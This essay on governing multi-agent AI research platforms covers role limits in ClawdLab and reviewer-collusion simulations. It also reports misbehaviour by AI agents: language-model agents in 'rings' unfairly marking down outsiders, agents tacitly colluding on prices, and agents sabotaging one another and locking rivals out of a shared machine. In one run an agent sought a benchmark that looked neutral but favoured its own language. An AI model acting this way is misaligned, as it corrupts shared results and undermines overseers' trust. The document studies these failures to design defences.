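Weidener and colleagues designed ClawdLab, a platform for research by AI agents, to make extra identities less useful. Each agent has one role and can do only that role's tasks. A scout, for example, can review literature but can't run an analysis. Only a lab's principal investigator can call a vote on finished work, and it is supposed to check the results with outside tools first. The vote counts only if at least half of the lab's active members take part. An operator who adds twenty scouts therefore gets more literature reviews, but can't get a false result accepted without the investigator's help.

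The defence is weaker against an operator who wants to block other agents' work. If six fake agents join a lab with five honest members, they can vote down every result the investigator puts forward. Any member can also file a critique, which the lab must resolve before voting, so an operator could delay a rival's work by filing many critiques.

Weidener and colleagues identify a dishonest principal investigator as the main remaining danger, and rely on public records to expose one. Even an honest investigator has a lot of power, because it owns the research plan and a lab can have only one active hypothesis at a time. The platform therefore needs many labs with different investigators to stay diverse. The developers had tested ClawdLab only with their own agents, so nobody knows how well these rules work against outsiders.

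### Reviewers who help their allies

Reviewers who also compete for funding have reason to favour their allies and mark down their rivals. *When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 6,660 simulated conferences where every participant was both an author and a reviewer. Members of a "ring" gave one another's papers the top score.

A ring's reach depends on how the conference assigns reviewers. Suppose each paper gets *R* random reviewers from a pool of *A* researchers, including the author, and the author has *m* allies. The expected number of allies among the reviewers is

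E = Rm / (A − 1)

With four reviewers per paper, a 20-member ring in a pool of 10,000 has an *E* of 0.0076, so fewer than one in a hundred of the ring's papers reaches an ally. When one does, the inflated score changes the decision only about a third of the time.

Large conferences often let reviewers bid for the papers they want to review, which removes this protection. If the conference grants each ally's bid with probability π, the chance that at least one ally reviews the paper is at least 1 − (1 − π)^m, however large the pool is. For the 20-member ring, granting 10% of bids raises that chance to 86%. For a pool of 10,000, the table shows the share of a ring's papers that were accepted because of an ally's score.

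| Assignment of reviewers | Ring of 5 | Ring of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.055% | 0.243% |
| 10% of allies' bids granted | 11.2% | 42.7% |
| 30% of allies' bids granted | 29.2% | 71.0% |

Randomly assigning reviewers protects a smaller community much less. In a community of 300 principal investigators, about the size of Research City, a 20-member ring would have an ally reviewing roughly 23% of its papers.

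Li and colleagues also ran 90 conferences with agents based on two language models, DeepSeek and Qwen. Under the standard submission rule, DeepSeek agents in a ring took 75% of their opportunities to mark down an outsider's paper, compared with 12% for agents outside the rings. Ring members had been told to maximise the whole ring's acceptances, which gave them a reason to mark outsiders down, but they still did so 39% of the time when told to count only their own papers. Qwen agents showed a smaller difference in the same direction.

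Any swarm that divides its agents into teams could have this problem, because membership alone may make agents less fair to outsiders. However, the instructions offered the agents the option of lowering a rival's score, so the result may overstate how often agents would think of doing this themselves.

Li and colleagues recommend capping the probability that a given reviewer gets a given paper. They also suggest dropping each paper's highest and lowest scores before averaging, which removed 31% of a ring's advantage in pools of 50. In their simulations, a limit on the number of allies per agent kept the damage small, but a real conference would have to find out who the allies were. Allowing only authors with accepted papers to review makes matters worse once reviewers mark down rivals, because established authors then do all the reviewing and newcomers can't retaliate.

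Research City avoids these rings by using a fixed panel of judges that don't compete for grants and never exchange messages with applicants. But the same three judges decide every call, so their tastes could shape the whole city's work. Dropping the highest and lowest scores would work badly here because the boldness judge's score, the only one meant to reward unusual ideas, is usually the lowest of the three.

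Separating judges from applicants doesn't rule out all collusion. When Anthropic had agents compete as sellers, the agents kept prices high without private messages by matching the prices on a public list. Applicants might likewise coordinate by studying which past proposals won.

### Who writes the calls

The mayor has a lot of influence over which proposals get computing power. The mayor writes the calls for proposals, chooses which labs receive them, sets the judges' instructions and can score proposals alongside the panel. The mayor can't assign work to an investigator, but a lab that wants to study something outside the current calls has to wait for one that allows it.

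The growth project shows how this influence can build up without anyone intending it. The labs' papers shaped the mayor's next call, which brought more papers on the same technique. Asaria and colleagues say the increasing specificity came from the labs, which seems true, but the mayor chose to follow it. Reserving a fixed share of the pool for calls that name no topic would limit the effect. The written refusals could also help if the mayor reads them and sometimes changes course.

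Having agents write the calls wouldn't necessarily make the work more varied, since agents with a shared prior could write similar ones. There are also good reasons for a human to keep this job. Törnberg argues that people should set the goals and acceptable risks of AI research and let agents choose the methods, provided that whoever sets the goals is accountable to those affected. In Research City, one person sets the goals. Asaria and colleagues note that agents could in principle rewrite the calls, invitations and judging instructions, which are all text, but couldn't enlarge the pool of computing, so they see the pool as the natural point of human control.

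### Control of the shared machine

Review and grants do little good if an agent can bypass them. Research City's funding rules kept the labs separate, but their jobs ran on shared computers where an agent could see other labs' work. In one funded project, an agent looked through these jobs, mistook another lab's experiment for its own earlier work and cited its results.

An agent with broad access rights can do worse, as Anthropic found in a test published in August 2026. Three copies of the same model had four hours to convert one program on a shared machine into another programming language. Each had instructions to use a different language, and at first none knew about the others. Anthropic ran the test 120 times with each model.

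With every model, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. In many runs, one agent won by locking the others out of the machine. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never reached a settlement. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, although in some of these an agent had first locked the others out before restoring their access.

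Here, an agent dominates through access rights alone. It doesn't need a better result or reputation, and nothing the other agents know or believe can stop it. The test made conflict unusually likely because only one language could win, whereas research labs can usually pursue different methods side by side. But labs that share limited GPUs could face a similar conflict.

The high truce rate is good news for safety, but a truce doesn't always preserve the alternatives. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to choose a language by comparing how well the program ran in each. In one run, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two agents abandoned their versions. Research agents that choose their own benchmark could likewise look for one that favours their own approach.

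Newer models' better judgement clearly helps, but a swarm shouldn't have to depend on it. Its operators can give each lab a separate workspace and a guaranteed share of the computing power, and deny all research agents permission to change one another's access.
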